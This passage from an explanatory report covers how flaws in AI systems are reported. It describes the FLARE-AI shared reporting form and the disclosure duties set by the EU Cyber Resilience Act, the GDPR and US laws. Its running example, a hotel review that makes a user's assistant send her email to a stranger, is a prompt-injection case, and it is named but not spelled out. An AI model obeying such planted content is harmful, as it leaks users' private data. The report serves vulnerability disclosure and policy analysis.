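In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of the shared reporting system that Longpre and others had proposed earlier. They first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, but the team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the reporter has published the flaw or will soon. A vendor needs to know this to plan an embargo.

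The forms also require very different amounts of information. OpenAI's security form has four required fields, Anthropic's has five, Google's has eight or nine, and CERT/CC's has 13. A researcher who reported one flaw to all four would fill in at least 30 required fields, many of them for the same facts. FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, since a vendor often needs to know the exact model version and how the reporter accessed it.

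The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The third stops people from submitting evidence that may be illegal to possess, and directs them to the proper authorities. The answers to the first two determine which questions follow. FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report, which the researcher can download or send to developers, coordinators and databases of their choice. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing on its own servers.

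When a report names a model, FLARE-AI automatically adds the relevant companies, coordinators and incident databases to the distribution list. This would spare researchers a lot of copying, but other parts of coordination are harder than sending a report. A researcher with an unfixed flaw in Ana's assistant would need to check the list carefully, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and some incident databases exist to publish what they receive. The recipients would still have to agree on a publication date.

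FLARE-AI has had only one small test so far, in which security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had found before. Their feedback led the team to clarify terms and add "unknown" as an answer. The team hasn't yet measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or speeds up repairs. FLARE-AI also leaves to future work the flaws that spread through connections between services, which is a significant gap for integrations.

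### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for manufacturers to report certain flaws in software and other digital products. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. They begin when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send:

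1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning about it.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it.
3. A final report within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available.

The final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification. All these reports go through one platform to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

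The law defines an exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on test accounts doesn't count. None of the published accounts of Copilot, Rovo or Claude's extension describes a real attack, so on those facts alone the vendors would have had no exploited vulnerability to report. Unfortunately, the definition also makes a vendor with poor logging less likely to have to report, because it has no evidence of attacks it can't detect.

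The law only partly covers hosted software. It applies to products sold or supplied in the EU, including installed programs and apps, and to a manufacturer's own remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. It would therefore cover Ana's browser extension and the vendor's servers that the extension relies on, but probably not an assistant available only as a website. Larger cloud providers have separate incident-reporting duties under another EU law, NIS2. Exchanging data with an assistant through a connector does not by itself make a mail service part of the assistant's product.

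After learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, the manufacturer must separately inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users of the product, and tell them about any steps they can take. The law sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national response team may inform users itself.

A broader duty begins on 11 December 2027, when most of the law takes effect. Manufacturers will then have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, whether or not anyone exploited them, and may delay publication only for good reason. For products within the law's scope, this would end much of the argument about silent fixes. Manufacturers will also have to report flaws they find in components to whoever makes or maintains them.

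The reports go to authorities, so outsiders will be slow to learn how well the reporting works. ENISA has until September 2028 to deliver its first report on trends in these reports.

### Other duties in the EU, the UK and the United States

When someone has actually gained unauthorised access to personal data, the GDPR, the European data protection law, requires the organisation responsible for the data to tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. The UK has kept both duties in its own version of the law. If Ana uses the assistant at work, her employer is normally the responsible organisation. The vendor must tell the employer, which then decides whether to tell her.

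In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. It also proposed a single entry point for reports required under several EU laws.

US federal law imposes no general duty to announce a software flaw. Every state has a data breach law, but these laws cover only listed kinds of data, so the theft of Ana's hotel booking alone might not trigger one. California's law on frontier AI covers the most serious safety incidents, such as those involving deaths, so a mailbox leak wouldn't normally qualify.

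| Law | What triggers it | Telling authorities | Telling users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Affected users, or all users where appropriate |
| EU and UK GDPR | Breach of personal data | 72 hours, unless risk is unlikely | Without undue delay, if risk is high |
| California breach law | Theft of listed kinds of personal data | 15 days after telling users, if more than 500 residents are affected | Within 30 days |
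| California frontier AI law | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty |
| US securities rules | A listed company judges a security incident material | Public filing within four business days | Only through the filing |

Suppose a researcher shows that a hotel review can make Ana's assistant send her email to a stranger, and the vendor fixes the flaw on its servers the same day. If the vendor finds no sign of an attack, none of these laws currently requires it to tell her. If it finds in its logs that a stranger took her messages, the GDPR applies, and the Cyber Resilience Act may as well. Her employer might then have 72 hours from learning of the breach to decide what to report, and it would depend on the vendor for most of the facts.
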